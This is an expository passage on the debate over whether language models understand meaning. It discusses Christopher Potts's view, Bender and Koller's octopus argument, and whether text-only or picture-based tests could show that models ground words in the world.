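Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, says in Luohan Academy's interview *Chris Potts* that there is growing evidence that models are learning to map linguistic forms to concepts people would recognise. He thinks this suggests that they are "on the road to true understanding". He adds that such a mapping should make their behaviour more systematic, but not necessarily more trustworthy. The disagreement over whether models understand language is partly about whether concepts learned from text are enough for meaning or a link to something outside the text is also needed.

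*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) takes a middle position. It accepts that enough data could, in theory, produce a program that no one could distinguish from a person by exchanging messages, but doubts that scale alone is a realistic way to produce one.

Adding an entailment test to a comprehension test has little bearing on this dispute. It gives the octopus another chance to fail, so success on both would count somewhat against the prediction that it must eventually be exposed. Consistent answers across the two formats would also fit Potts's view that models are becoming more systematic. But Bender and Koller's main argument is about what a system can learn from its training data. Because both tests consist entirely of text, neither could show that a model connects the word "train" with actual trains rather than only with other words.

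A test could examine that connection by asking a model to choose the picture that fits a passage, as Sugawara and colleagues suggest. But a model would need to be able to process pictures to take such a test, and it would normally have learned to do so from images. Bender and Koller allow that a model that connects words with images may learn meaning, so such a model's success wouldn't contradict them.
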